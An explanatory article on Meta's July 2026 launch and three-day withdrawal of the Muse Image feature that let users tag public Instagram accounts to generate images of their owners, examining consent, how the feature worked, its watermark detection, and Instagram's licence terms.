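# Meta's withdrawal of Muse Image's Instagram tagging feature, July 2026

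## What Meta launched on 7 July 2026 and withdrew on 10 July

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released Muse Image, an AI model that makes and edits pictures, on 7 July 2026. One of its launch features let a user type @ and another person's Instagram username to get a new picture based on that account's photos. The account holder did not have to agree and was not notified. Meta removed this tagging feature after three days of protest but kept the model, which is still available. Many headlines that weekend wrongly reported that Muse Image itself had been withdrawn.

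The dispute was mostly about consent. Anyone can see the posts on a public Instagram account without the owner's approval. Meta treated people with public accounts as willing to have their photos reused unless they had turned reuse off. Critics argued that making photos public did not mean agreeing to their reuse.

### The model and where it ran

People use Muse Image through Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, which is available in its own app, on the web and inside the company's social apps. A user describes a picture in ordinary language, with or without photos attached, and the model produces it. Muse Image came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division that Meta had rebuilt over the previous year under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, according to ICT Business' *Meta Unveils Muse Image AI Model*. The division had released a language model, Muse Spark, in April. Muse Spark interprets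 the request, gathers information and plans, and then Muse Image generates the picture, according to Wang's account as reported in *Meta's Muse Image Explained* (Gonzales, 2026).

In its technical post, *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta said Muse Image ranked second on Arena, a leaderboard based on human preference, both for making images from text and for editing existing ones. The post also described how the model could combine people, objects, clothing and settings from many pictures into a single new one. That ability made it possible to put a tagged stranger into an invented scene.

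On launch day the model was available in the Meta AI app, on the website meta.ai, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and on WhatsApp in what Meta called "limited countries". Meta planned to add it to Facebook and Messenger later, and to make it available to advertisers. Everyday use was free, and paying subscribers got larger allowances.

### The tagging feature as Meta advertised it

Meta has since deleted the passage on tagging from its launch post, so the original wording is now available mainly in news reports. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) quotes a long extract. Meta suggested using the feature to design an event invitation, mock up a joint creative concept or make a personalised graphic. It explained that "tagging a username lets Meta AI use public photos to build a visual" that would be ready to post.

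These examples are sociable, and Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt* described the feature as a way of tagging a friend. However, users could tag any adult's public account, even if the two people had never had any contact, as Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) made clear. When a reporter tried the tool for Digital Camera World's *Instagram’s controversial AI won’t just copy your face*, tagging a photographer's profile was also enough to make Muse Image imitate that photographer's style.

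DIGIT, a technology news site, quoted Meta as promising users "control over how your content can be tagged for AI creation" through a setting they could turn off. The setting was in Instagram's menu for sharing and reuse, and it was on by default for adults' public accounts. Instagram's help page, which MacRumors quoted, listed AI creation in that menu alongside older kinds of reuse such as remixes and stickers.

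Meta automatically excluded private accounts and the accounts of users under 18 from the start, a company spokesperson told The Guardian in a statement that appears in eWeek's *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*. The feature still covered every adult with a public account who had not opted out, including people who had never opened Meta AI.

### From launch to withdrawal

Meta published *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the launch post, on its news site at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 7 July. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, recounted two reports about the tagging feature from the same day. The Verge pointed out that a prompt could bring in other people's accounts and their likenesses, and WIRED told readers how to opt out. WIRED's instructions showed that people who wanted to stay public but keep out of other people's AI pictures had to go several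 steps down into Instagram's settings to use the promised control.

Instagram users protested by sharing those instructions in what AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) described as a flurry of posts. By Thursday 9 July, SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, was urging its members and all other Instagram users to opt out.

Axios reported on Friday 10 July that Meta's policy was unchanged. The company was still pointing to built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Wang told Axios that Meta was "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be". In hindsight, this suggests Meta may already have been moving towards a decision, though nothing public confirms this.

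Meta announced the withdrawal at 3:45 p.m. Pacific time the same day, in an update at the top of its launch post. The company wrote that it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and let people control whether others could reference their public content. It said it had heard that the feature "missed the mark" and that it was therefore "no longer available". Meta made no separate announcement. *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) reported the withdrawal 42 minutes after the update.

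The update came 76 hours and 40 minutes after the launch post. The feature may have started or stopped working slightly before or after those announcements, since Meta was still rolling the model out when the protest began.

Meta also seems to have edited the division's technical post. Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) quoted a line from the launch material saying that Muse Image "draws on Instagram for social context". The matching sentence in the current version of the technical post ends just before those words. Unlike the launch post, the technical post has no dated note about a revision.

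### What went and what stayed

Meta removed one thing, the ability to tag a public Instagram account in a prompt so that Meta AI would use its photos. The amended launch post still offers the rest:

- making images from a written description in Meta AI;
- editing photos that users supply themselves, which includes blending several into one picture and sketching the desired changes directly on the image;
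- presets, meaning ready-made prompts that restore an old family photo, say, or turn a portrait into a clay figure;
- redesigns of a photographed room, using real products from the web or from Facebook Marketplace, Facebook's section for buying and selling;
- more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories;
- image generation in WhatsApp chats with Meta AI, in the countries that had it.

The plans for Facebook, Messenger and advertisers also stayed in the post.

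The reuse setting also remained after Meta withdrew the feature. Pixsy's *Meta's Muse Image and your Instagram photos* (2026), a guide from a company that sells image-protection services, still told readers in October to turn the switches off if they wanted to limit reuse of their posts. Users can no longer type a username and have Meta fetch the photos, but the model still accepts uploads, so a user who has saved a picture of somebody else can presumably still upload it.

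Meta also has a separate tool for putting real people into AI pictures. Unlike the tagging feature, it is opt-in, meaning that it leaves people out until they agree. Meta's help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* describes a section of the Meta AI app named "Your likeness", where people who want to appear in AI images photograph themselves and then choose who may use the result: only themselves, followers they approve, followers they follow back, or everyone.

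Reports that Meta had withdrawn Muse Image as a whole were common but wrong. Two appeared on 11 July: Stan (2026), *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, and Cabral (2026), *Meta forced to pull Muse AI image tool amid backlash over privacy*. Android Central's *Meta pulls Muse Image AI from Instagram following huge privacy uproar* (2026) followed on 13 July. The last headline refers only to Instagram, but it is also wrong, because Meta kept the Story effects, which run on Muse Image.

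Android Central's mistake is easy to trace because its article relies on the news agency Reuters. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey of Reuters, correctly reported that Meta was discontinuing a feature that made images from public Instagram accounts. Three paragraphs later, though, it introduced Muse Image as a model and in the next sentence called it "the feature". Anyone who took "feature" to mean the same thing in both places would conclude that Meta had scrapped the model. Protesters had already blurred the distinction. SAG-AFTRA urged people to opt out of "Muse Image", when what they could opt out of was the reuse of their posts.

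Other outlets distinguished the withdrawn feature from Muse Image itself. Engadget's *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* refers to a single Muse Image capability, and AsiaOne wrote of "a feature" of a new tool. Later sources support these reports. On 14 July, Gatemand (2026), in *Meta puts AI image studio into social feeds*, described a rollout still under way. Meta's developer website lists Muse Image beside the language model Muse Spark 1.3, which is newer than version 1.1, released on 9 July. Pixsy's October guide says Muse Image is still available.

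### Whether Facebook photos were included

Common Dreams, citing WIRED, reported that users could take photos from any public "Instagram and Facebook accounts". The mention of Facebook is probably a mistake. The WIRED passage that Common Dreams quotes only explains how to opt out on Instagram, by opening the app, going to the profile and finding the switches for posts and reels. Those steps would not have protected Facebook photos, and a guide to opting out would probably have mentioned Facebook if its photos could also be used.

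Meta's wording also suggests that the feature covered only Instagram accounts. In the deleted passage, Meta told users they could tag Instagram accounts, and its 10 July update mentions only "public Instagram accounts". Muse Image was not yet running on Facebook.

Facebook did have a part in the launch, which may be where the confusion began. Meta AI could use furniture from Facebook Marketplace to help someone redesign a room. Thurrott's *Meta’s New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos* lists the model's possible sources as web images, Marketplace products and pictures from public Instagram accounts. Marketplace products are the only Facebook material in that list, so unless another document shows otherwise, the feature is best understood as limited to Instagram photos.

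### Where tagging worked

Where a person could tag others and where a person could be tagged are separate matters, and the evidence on them differs.

The reporting firmly establishes only the United States as a country where people could tag others. Engadget's launch-day article said the model was launching there first, with more countries to come. tbreak's *Meta’s Muse Image lets people tag your Instagram in AI prompts* also described an American rollout and told readers in the United Arab Emirates not to expect the full set of functions yet. Outlook Business' *Meta's Muse AI Explained* said the feature had not launched in India, and Gatemand found no date for South Africa. Some uncertainty remains because Meta gave no country limit for the Meta AI app or meta.ai in its technical post, and never named the countries where WhatsApp users had the model. A WhatsApp launch in a country would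 not by itself show that people there could tag anyone, because Meta's deleted text placed tagging in the Meta AI app.

The accounts open to tagging were probably spread much more widely. Meta referred to public Instagram accounts without restricting them by country. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that Allegra Spender, an independent member of parliament in Australia, spoke out against the tool and opted out at once, so the opt-out setting must have reached Australian accounts. This does not prove that an American user ever tagged an Australian one. It does suggest that Meta had enrolled people in countries where the feature may never have been available, and that they could appear in pictures made with a tool they could not try.

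### What Meta did not disclose

Nobody outside Meta can work out how much people used the feature in those three days. PPC Land, a trade publication for online marketing, noted that Meta gave no figure for the images people had made with it or for the accounts whose photos they had used. Meta had sent account holders no notifications, so, as TechSpot observed, they could not tell how many images other people were making from their photos. The scale of the protest does not show how heavily people used the feature, because the posts that spread were warnings about what it allowed.

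In its 10 July update, Meta wrote that the feature was no longer available. It did not say whether it would delete the images people had already made with the feature or notify the account holders involved.

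## How tagging an account produced an image, and how this differs from training

Meta never fully explained how the tagging feature turned a username into a picture. The launch post's passage on tagging, since deleted but reprinted by the Nigerian trade publication Marketing Edge, was three sentences long. The current version of Meta's lengthy technical post on Muse Image doesn't mention tagging. These documents and journalists' tests in July establish most of the sequence, but some of the links between steps are inferred.

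### From a username to a picture

A user typed a request in the Meta AI app that included @ and an Instagram username. Meta's software then had to check that the account was public, belonged to an adult and had the reuse setting on. Meta disclosed these conditions, but not how or when it checked them. Hillary Grigonis saw the reuse setting work when she tested the feature for Digital Camera World. Hers was still off after she updated Instagram, and Meta AI would not make a picture of her. Instagram also let people turn off reuse for a single post, so the software presumably checked posts as well as accounts.

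If the account passed, Meta AI took publicly visible photos from the profile, according to The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive*. Meta did not disclose how many photos it used, how it chose them, or how the software identified the right face. Instagram photos often show friends, children and passers-by, so the system must somehow pick out the account holder. It might compare faces with the profile photo, select the face that appears most often, or leave the choice to the model.

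The system then planned the image, a step Meta documented for other kinds of request. Muse Spark and Muse Image share tools and plan together, which according to Meta's launch post includes arranging the layout, looking up current information on the web and blending several pictures. In the technical post's example, an infographic on how the Moon formed, the system looked up scientific diagrams, laid out six panels and then wrote an exact prompt for the image generator. It probably handled a request with a tagged account the same way. If so, it would have expanded a few words about a friend on a pirate ship into a much longer description and sent that to the image generator with the friend's photos.

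Muse Image can then compose a scene from those attachments, because it accepts prompts that mix pictures and words. One of Meta's examples asks for a person riding a bike, wearing a certain garment and passing three others on a park bench, with an uploaded picture in place of each description. A picture given to a model with a prompt, to guide one particular output, is called a reference image. Tagging an account most likely added its photos to the prompt as reference images automatically, a step users otherwise do by hand. Meta's wording supports this reading. In its 10 July update, Meta mentioned accounts that people "want to reference", and on the help page for its opt-in likeness tool it calls the stored pictures of a person "reference photos".

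Muse Image also checks its own drafts. It fixes small faults with local edits, starts again when larger parts are wrong, and sometimes uses a tool such as web search or code. In one of Meta's examples, the system restored a missing division sign to a formula on a magazine page. This behaviour emerged without Meta's researchers designing it, because corrected pictures received higher rewards during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for better results.

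The researchers also found that people preferred the results when the model used more computation per request. Each time the computation grew by the same factor, the preference rating rose by roughly the same amount. Generating many images and keeping the best one helped at first, but the gains soon ran out, and using the same computation for reasoning helped more. Meta has not disclosed whether the model also checked its drafts for resemblance to the person when a user tagged an account.

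At the end the user had a picture to download or post anywhere, and could keep changing it in the same conversation.

### What journalists got when they tried it

Grigonis tried three usernames, including her own, before she found a public profile with loose enough settings. Meta AI then produced a fake picture that closely resembled the real person, who got no notification. She attributed the refusals to the reuse setting, though she could see the settings only for her own account.

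Grigonis, who shoots weddings and portraits, was logged in as herself when Muse Image copied her own style in her test. When she switched to a different account and made the same request, Meta AI replied that it could not use her photography account and suggested that she describe the look in words instead. Her test shows that the model could copy a photographic style from an account as well as a face, but not that a stranger could copy the style of a photographer who had turned reuse off. Nothing in her results suggests that the model would have refused to copy photographers who had left reuse on, though whether they have grounds to object is a separate question.

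CNET ran the other well-known test. Torres (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Can Generate Photos Using Your Instagram*, cites the CNET article, in which the reporter's headline described already having used the tool to "Deepfake My Friend's Instagram". A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture, video or recording of a real person. According to *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026), a podcast episode from the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American organisation that advises people on identity theft, the reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague didn't know until somebody told her.

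The two journalists' successful attempts show that the feature worked on real people without their knowledge and took no skill to use. They don't show how often it worked, and nothing suggests that either journalist asked for a picture that Meta's rules forbade. Other image generators could already work from photos of a person, but users had to find and upload the photos first, which tagging made unnecessary.

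### Reference images and training

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers on a large body of data before people use it. People confuse training with reference use because both can start from the same public Instagram photo, but they affect the person in the photo differently.

| | Use as a reference image | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Can it single out one person? | Yes, the user names the account | Rarely, except for people with very many photos in the data |
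| When does it happen? | Whenever a user sends a prompt | Before the model's release |
| Who starts it? | Any user | The company |
| What does switching off achieve? | It blocks new pictures, but finished ones remain | At best, it keeps photos out of later training |

Meta trained an earlier image model, Emu, on 1.1 billion public photos from Facebook and Instagram, according to Futurism's *Emu-tional Damage*. One person's 500 photos would make up less than one two-millionth of a collection that size. Those photos would help the model learn what faces, kitchens and beaches look like in general, but a user could not normally get that person's face by typing their name. A handful of the same photos supplied as reference images would have a much stronger effect, because the model would be using them to make a picture of that person.

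Famous people are an exception, since a model's training data may include thousands of pictures labeled with their names. Meta still tells users on its help page about generating images that they can make pictures of "certain public figures". Muse Image can also search the web for visual references, which may make famous people easier to depict even without tagging. Tagging made the biggest difference for people who are not famous, because the model had no other way to find their faces.

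A technique between the two is to briefly train a copy of a model on a few photos of one person. Meta probably did not do this for tagged accounts, because the training usually takes minutes and CNET's reporter got a picture in under a minute. Muse Image also doesn't need this training to combine people from several reference images.

Opting out of image reuse also differed from opting out of training. According to TechSpot, turning off reuse for posts and reels stopped others from making new pictures from an account's photos but did not delete existing ones. Android Authority added that making the account private did not delete them either. The setting did not address training. Its label, as Grigonis recorded it, was "Allow people to reuse your content on Instagram and with AI features", which refers to what other users may do, not what Meta may do. If a company agrees to leave someone's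 photos out of training, this affects only the models it trains afterwards. A finished model keeps what it learned from the photos unless the company retrains or alters it.

Meta has not disclosed what data it used to train Muse Image. The technical post discusses the training method but not the training images. Meta's terms have long allowed it to train on public posts, as PetaPixel's *Meta Launches AI Selfie Generator ‘Imagine Me’* (2024) reported, and it trained Emu on them. It may well have done the same for Muse Image, but this is an inference from past practice.

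### What the withdrawal changed

When Meta removed the tagging feature, it did not announce any change to the model or to its rules on training. If Muse Image was trained on public Instagram photos before July, removing the feature did not undo that training, and Meta remains as free to train its next model on such photos as it was before the launch.

However, Meta uses people's interactions with its AI to improve its AI, according to the same help page on generating images, and a tagged request was one such interaction. If Meta counted the fetched photos or the finished picture as part of that interaction, the feature could have supplied some new training material during the three days it was available. Meta has not addressed this. Withdrawing the feature would have stopped any further supply, but would not have removed what Meta had already collected.

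Some commentary nevertheless treated the protest as one about training. CMS, an international law firm, wrote in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that concerns "centred on using publicly posted content to train an AI image generator" without meaningful notice. The commentary is right that people also objected to the default, the missing notifications and the danger of impersonation, but it misidentifies the central complaint. Torres instead conflated training and reference use in one analogy, comparing Muse Image to a copying machine that had reviewed millions of photos (training) and then learned a person's appearance from their profile (reference use).

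J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, complained to Axios that a person's face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". The danger Branch described came from other users. SAG-AFTRA told people to turn off reuse, which would not have protected them from training. The talent agency CAA demanded documented consent for any use of a person's image or work by third parties, "including AI models". That demand could cover training too, but CAA made it in response to a feature that let strangers make pictures of its clients.

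Many people object to training on public posts, and photographers campaigned against Meta over it in 2024. Meta's withdrawal of the tagging feature on 10 July 2026 did not address that objection.

### Rules on what the model may produce

While the feature was live, Meta defended itself by citing its rules against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Software is supposed to stop Muse Image from making such pictures, and The Next Web's *Meta debuts Muse Image* reported that these precautions also cover child sexual abuse material. If someone gets a forbidden picture anyway and posts it on one of Meta's platforms, the company can remove it and restrict or disable the account.

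Filters of this kind can prevent some of the worst uses, but Meta gave no figures in either launch document on how often they fail. Meta also can't remove pictures from platforms it doesn't own, and it advertised Muse Image as a way to make pictures people could download and share anywhere.

A bigger limitation is that the rules cover what a picture shows, not whether the person in it consented. CNET's pirate image was neither violent nor sexual, so even a filter that worked perfectly would have allowed it.

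Defamation is especially hard to filter because it depends on facts outside the picture. In the launch post, Meta suggests asking for an image of yourself in front of a historical landmark. The same request with somebody else tagged would have given a filter nothing more to detect, but the image could have harmed that person if they had told an employer they were at home ill.

### Content Seal

Content Seal is Meta's invisible watermark for AI pictures, a pattern of small changes to an image that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) contrasts the method with visible marks, which can distract viewers, and with metadata, the descriptive information attached to a file. Meta has released open-source watermarking tools under the name Meta Seal, but the version in Muse Image is proprietary, according to Engadget's *Meta built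 an AI detection tool to ID images and video*.

Meta puts the watermark in pictures that people make with Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, so pictures made by tagging probably had it too. Meta also released a preview of a web page where anyone can upload a picture to check for the watermark. In its technical post, Meta said the watermark "stays intact" through cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots.

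Engadget's reporter found that the detector recognised both edited and wholly generated pictures, including in screenshots. In a test republished by GDN Online, Reuters made 40 pictures with Muse Image, and the detector verified all of them. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector failed to verify 22 of them (55%). Meta responded that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, pointed out in its own review of detection tools that cropping is one of the most common things people do to a picture.

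This makes a negative result hard to interpret. Meta's guidance is that a picture without a detectable mark is unlikely to have come from Meta AI. But suppose someone checks 100 pictures cropped as heavily as those in the Reuters test, and half of them came from Muse Image. If the detector never flags a picture by mistake, it would miss about 27 or 28 of the 50 Muse Image pictures and correctly pass the other 50. More than a third of the pictures with a negative result would then be from Muse Image. A negative result is much better evidence when the picture is an uncropped original.

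When Engadget tried the detector, it also failed to recognise pictures from Meta's older models, and it stopped working for the day after a handful of uploads. Content Seal is incompatible with two established systems for marking AI pictures, Google's SynthID and the C2PA standard, so a newsroom that checks only for those would not find it. Meta had also dropped the small visible logo that some earlier versions of Meta AI put on pictures. Meta's *Parents guide to generative AI* had presented that logo as a way to keep people from mistaking AI pictures for real ones. People who come across a Muse Image picture see no sign of its origin unless they suspect something and check.

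A positive result from the detector shows only that somebody generated or edited the picture with Meta AI. It does not distinguish an invented scene from a real photo with a stranger erased from the background, or show who made the picture or whether the person in it agreed. The Decoder reported a related criticism, that a watermark may prove where a picture came from but does not stop anyone from making it. CNET's colleague could have used the detector to confirm that the pirate picture was fake, but only after finding out that it existed.

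## Whether posting in public gives permission for reuse

The colleague in CNET's pirate picture never agreed to appear in it. Under Meta's rules she did not have to, because her account was public and she had not turned reuse off. Meta never published a full argument for those rules, but a defender could build a reasonable one from four premises:

1. Everyone could already see the photos on a public account.
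2. Anyone could already save one of those photos and edit it with another AI tool.
3. Instagram's users had accepted terms that license their content to the company.
4. People who minded could refuse.

On this argument, Meta needed no further permission to let one user make pictures from another's photos.

Meta explicitly stated only the premise about refusal. Mediaweek, an Australian trade publication, reported that Meta promised a setting to control tagging on launch day, and eWeek reported that a spokesperson later called the controls "easy-to-use". Meta assumed the premise about visibility, referring to "public photos" and leaving out private accounts. The other two premises do not appear in Meta's launch post, its 10 July update or the spokesperson's reported remarks, so this section supplies them on Meta's behalf. Others had already stated them. Tuta's *Meta's new AI, Muse, lets anyone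 edit your Instagram photos* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells encrypted email, raises the screenshot argument in order to rebut it. Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won't stop Meta AI from using your content* makes the licence argument, but about AI training.

### Seeing and using

The photos were visible to everyone, and people who choose a public account can't reasonably object when strangers look at their pictures or talk about them. But letting strangers see a photo doesn't give them permission to make something from it, just as a busker who performs in the street hasn't agreed to appear in a passer-by's advertisement.

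Meta's own design fits this distinction. The company let adults with public accounts refuse, and it wrote afterwards that it had wanted people to have this control. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had already given permission by posting in public.

A lot depends on whether users knew about tagging and could refuse it. Leaving the reuse setting on is decent evidence that a user who had read about tagging didn't mind it, but it shows nothing about a user who had never heard of it. MacRumors reported on 8 July that Meta was still rolling out the setting, so some users may not have had the choice at first.

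### The screenshot argument

Anyone could also save a public photo and edit it elsewhere. CMS called the underlying technology "not particularly novel", and people were taking photos from Instagram long before image generators existed. In Hyperallergic's *Why Does Instagram Keep Allowing My Images to Be Stolen?*, a photographer describes catching a brand using one of their pictures about once a week. One much-copied photo had helped sell beauty products, nutritional supplements and mental health coaching. Reporting a single copy to Instagram took 18 minutes.

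The photographer had not agreed to any of this. Being unable to prevent something isn't the same as permitting it, so the screenshot argument doesn't establish that Meta had permission. It may be a reason to think the feature added less harm, and that point needs an answer because removing tagging would have achieved nothing if it added no harm.

Tagging an account was easier than working from screenshots, since a mention was enough, as Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026) pointed out. Someone fixated on a former partner would have put up with the extra work of using screenshots, so tagging would have made little difference to them, but it would have made a large difference to the far greater number of bored colleagues with a passing idea for a joke.

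The feature also made it this easy to use photos from any eligible account. A user didn't need to know the person or have a picture of them, and a whole profile could give Muse Image more views of a face than one screenshot would.

Tagging also changed Meta's own role. When somebody takes a screenshot to another company's tool, Instagram has only hosted the photo, and its terms forbid users to collect information from the service automatically without permission. With tagging, Meta collected the photos with its own software, made the picture with its own model and advertised the result. That is a different kind of fault from failing to stop others from reusing the photos.

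The tagging feature exposed no photo that was previously hidden, and it made no new kind of picture possible. A determined person could get much the same result by uploading saved photos, and still can. In some respects tagging was safer than uploading a screenshot to another tool, which might have none of Meta's safeguards. Meta excluded the accounts of under-18s, respected the reuse setting and put an invisible watermark in the pictures it generated. It could presumably also trace an abusive picture to the account that requested it.

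A defender could therefore say that people will make these pictures anyway, so it is better that they do it where a refusal takes effect. This is the most persuasive form of the screenshot argument, but it works only if people mostly used tagging in place of screenshots. If tagging mostly attracted people who would never have bothered with a screenshot, it added more pictures than it made safe. Meta published no usage figures that would help show which happened.

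### The licence in Instagram's terms

Under the version of Instagram's *Terms of Use* dated 26 July 2022, users own their content but grant Meta "a non-exclusive, royalty-free, transferable, sub-licensable, worldwide license". The licence is non-exclusive, so users may also license the same photo to others, and royalty-free, so Meta pays nothing. It is also transferable, so Meta can pass it on, for instance to a buyer of Instagram, and sub-licensable, so Meta can allow others to do what it may do itself. Among other things, Meta may copy, display and modify the content and "create derivative works" from it, meaning new works based on the original, such as a film adapted from a novel.

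A newer version of Instagram's terms took effect on 1 January 2025. In *The 2 big changes in Instagram's 2025 Terms Update*, the lawyer Maria Spear Ollis identified new wording on fact-checking and a statement that people who disagree with the terms must stop using Instagram. She did not list the licence among the changes, and The Conversation quoted the same grant in 2018, so the current wording is probably the same or very close.

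Meta could reasonably argue that the licence in its terms covers tagging. A picture made from somebody's photo is plausibly a derivative work, and the licence allows Meta to make such works and to let others make them. The terms also provide for use by other people. The licence normally ends when a user deletes the content, but it continues where others have used it "in accordance with this license" and have not deleted it. The licence for a holiday photo might therefore continue after the user deleted it, if somebody else still had an AI picture made from it.

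However, Instagram's terms give no rights to third parties, so a user who tags a stranger needs a sub-licence from Meta. American courts have disagreed about how readily such a sub-licence arises. Above the Law (2020) contrasted a ruling that let an outside website rely on Instagram's licence with an older one, *Agence France Presse v. Morel*, in which the court refused to read Twitter's similar terms as a licence for everybody online. IP & Media Law Updates' *Instagram and Embedding Photos* reports that Facebook, as Meta was then called, said it could grant sub-licences but did not grant them to websites that embedded Instagram posts. The argument that Meta granted a sub-licence is stronger for tagging, since Meta built the feature and invited people to use it.

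The licence also applies only in a way "consistent with your privacy and application settings", so it did not cover reuse for anyone who had turned that setting off. For everyone else, Meta's default setting determined whether the licence allowed reuse.

The licence's stated purpose may also limit what it covers. Instagram says the company needs the licence "to provide the Service", meaning Instagram, but people did the tagging in the Meta AI app. Meta could reply that its terms describe Instagram as offering seamless experiences across the company's other products, though that would not settle the question.

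The licence's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover faces. It applies to content "covered by intellectual property rights (like photos or videos)", which includes a photograph but not the likeness of the person in it, because a likeness is not a work that anybody created. A separate permission lets Instagram show people's usernames and profile pictures beside adverts, but the 2022 terms contain no such permission for making new pictures of a user. Whether a person has rights over their likeness depends on statutes and court rulings, not on Instagram's terms.

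Popular Science's claim that Meta has free rein over anything users upload is too strong. The licence probably permitted Meta to edit an account holder's own photographs, but it is much weaker as permission to generate images of the account holder in new scenes, such as on a pirate ship.

### What users could have expected

Courts generally hold people to online terms whether or not they read them, according to FTC Guardian (2025), a private company's guide to social media fine print. If the licence did cover tagging, users would generally be bound by it, but that is much weaker evidence that they willingly agreed to it. Instagram accepts users from the age of 13, while The Conversation put the reading level of its terms closer to that of a university student. When the terms change, people accept the new version by continuing to use their accounts.

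Instagram had also encouraged its users to read the licence narrowly. Scientific American reported that after an earlier revolt over new terms, Instagram's chief executive apologised, restored the old agreement and said the company had never intended to sell people's photos. Facebook gave similar reassurances about its own terms in 2009. Users who had heard that the broad wording was only legal caution had some reason to feel misled when Meta built a feature that relied on the full scope of that wording.

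In the Washington Examiner's *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts* (2026), Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called tagging a new use of photos that people had been posting for years. Klosowski said the setting should have been opt-in because this use "certainly wasn't on anyone's mind when they signed up for Instagram years ago". CyberPeace also asked, in *Your Face, Their Prompt*, whether a decision to share photos socially should extend to AI systems that companies built years later.

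Taken literally, this objection would rule out too much. Nobody who joined Instagram in 2012 had most of its present features in mind, and few people would want the company to ask permission again before showing old posts in a new layout. The objection holds only if the new use is different enough from the old one to need a new decision. Using someone's beach photo to make a picture of them in a police cell is much further from the original use than showing the photo in a different grid.

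It is also stronger for old photos than for recent ones. Somebody who posted a selfie in June 2026 knew, or could easily have known, that AI tools could alter it, but had no particular reason to expect Instagram to fetch it for a stranger.

The Instagram help page quoted by MacRumors limited ordinary reuse of photos, such as in remixes and stickers, to those "shared after reuse became available". The next sentence on the page, about AI features, has no such cut-off. Meta may have applied one anyway, but it did not tell users. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) records that Instagram extended its privacy policy to Meta's AI products in December 2025. That change dealt with collecting information and personalising features, so even a careful reader would not have learned from it that tagging was coming.

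### Contextual integrity, applied to a holiday photo

Klosowski's objection leaves open how to tell a distant use from a close one. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a way in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She was writing about surveillance in public places, which older theories of privacy handled badly because the people being watched were already in plain view. Contextual integrity is the view that people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting where they shared it.

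Contextual integrity replaces the simple division between public and private with many settings, each with its own norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, lists home, work, the doctor's surgery, the bank and the shops among them. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a textbook on social research, gives the example of a doctor who shares a patient's records. Many patients would not mind if the records went to another doctor, but would mind if the same records were sold to a marketing company, a different recipient with a different purpose.

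Applying the theory means describing how information flowed before and after the new practice. For example, a woman might post a photo of herself on a beach to her public account, and a stranger might later tag her.

| | When she posts the photo | When the stranger tags her |
|---|---|---|
| Whom is the information about? | Her | Her |
| Who passes it on? | She does | Meta AI, at the stranger's request |
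| Who receives it? | Her followers and anyone who visits her profile | The stranger, and whoever the stranger sends the picture to |
| What is it? | How she looked on a real holiday | Her face in a scene that never happened |
| On what terms? | People look and comment under her name and caption | She doesn't find out, and the picture need not lead back to her |

Reuse changes everything about the flow of information except the person it is about. The argument from visibility misses these changes because it considers only who could see the original photo. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, names aggregation as one way digital technology disrupts the flow of information. Tagging could also aggregate information, by combining photos from different years to make one likeness.

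Nissenbaum (2007) describes existing norms as the "starting place" for an assessment, so a flow of information that departs from them counts against a new practice but may still be justified. Suppose a close friend tags the woman to make an invitation to her own birthday party and sends it to people who were on the same holiday. That use probably respects the norms, because she will see the picture within the hour and friends have long made silly pictures of each other. Meta advertised this sort of use. The problem was that the feature worked the same way for strangers.

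A weakness of contextual integrity is that somebody has to decide what the norms are. A defender of Meta could say that years of remixes and stickers had already made reuse normal on Instagram. This argument has some merit, although Yona, in *Meta's Muse AI Has Opted In Your Public Instagram Photos*, notes that people may get a notification when another account reuses their posts directly, which tagging never gave them. Norms also change with practice. If tagging had lasted for two years, people might have come to expect it, and the objection from contextual integrity would then have been weaker. The July protest suggests that they did not expect it yet, but the protesters were not a representative sample of Instagram's users.

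### Four hard cases

The argument that public visibility permits reuse is strongest for film stars. Their photos are everywhere, and tagging adds little to what anyone could do already. Fans have long made collages and drawings without asking, and most stars put up with it. Adverts are different, because stars sell their endorsements. The talent agency CAA asked for creators to be able to set restrictions, monitor use and prevent unauthorised endorsements, according to Axios. The norms of celebrity support that demand better where money or apparent endorsement is involved than for a fan's playful picture of a star.

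Tagging may be easiest to defend when the account belongs to a shop. The shop wants attention, it probably owns its product photos, and a product such as a lamp has no likeness to protect. A customer who tagged a furniture shop to see its lamp in a drawing of their living room would be doing the shop a favour. The risk is a false picture that people believe, such as one showing the shop at an event it had nothing to do with. eWeek warned of this and added that going private may not suit those who depend on being seen. Permission to reuse is a sensible default for shops, provided that they can withdraw it.

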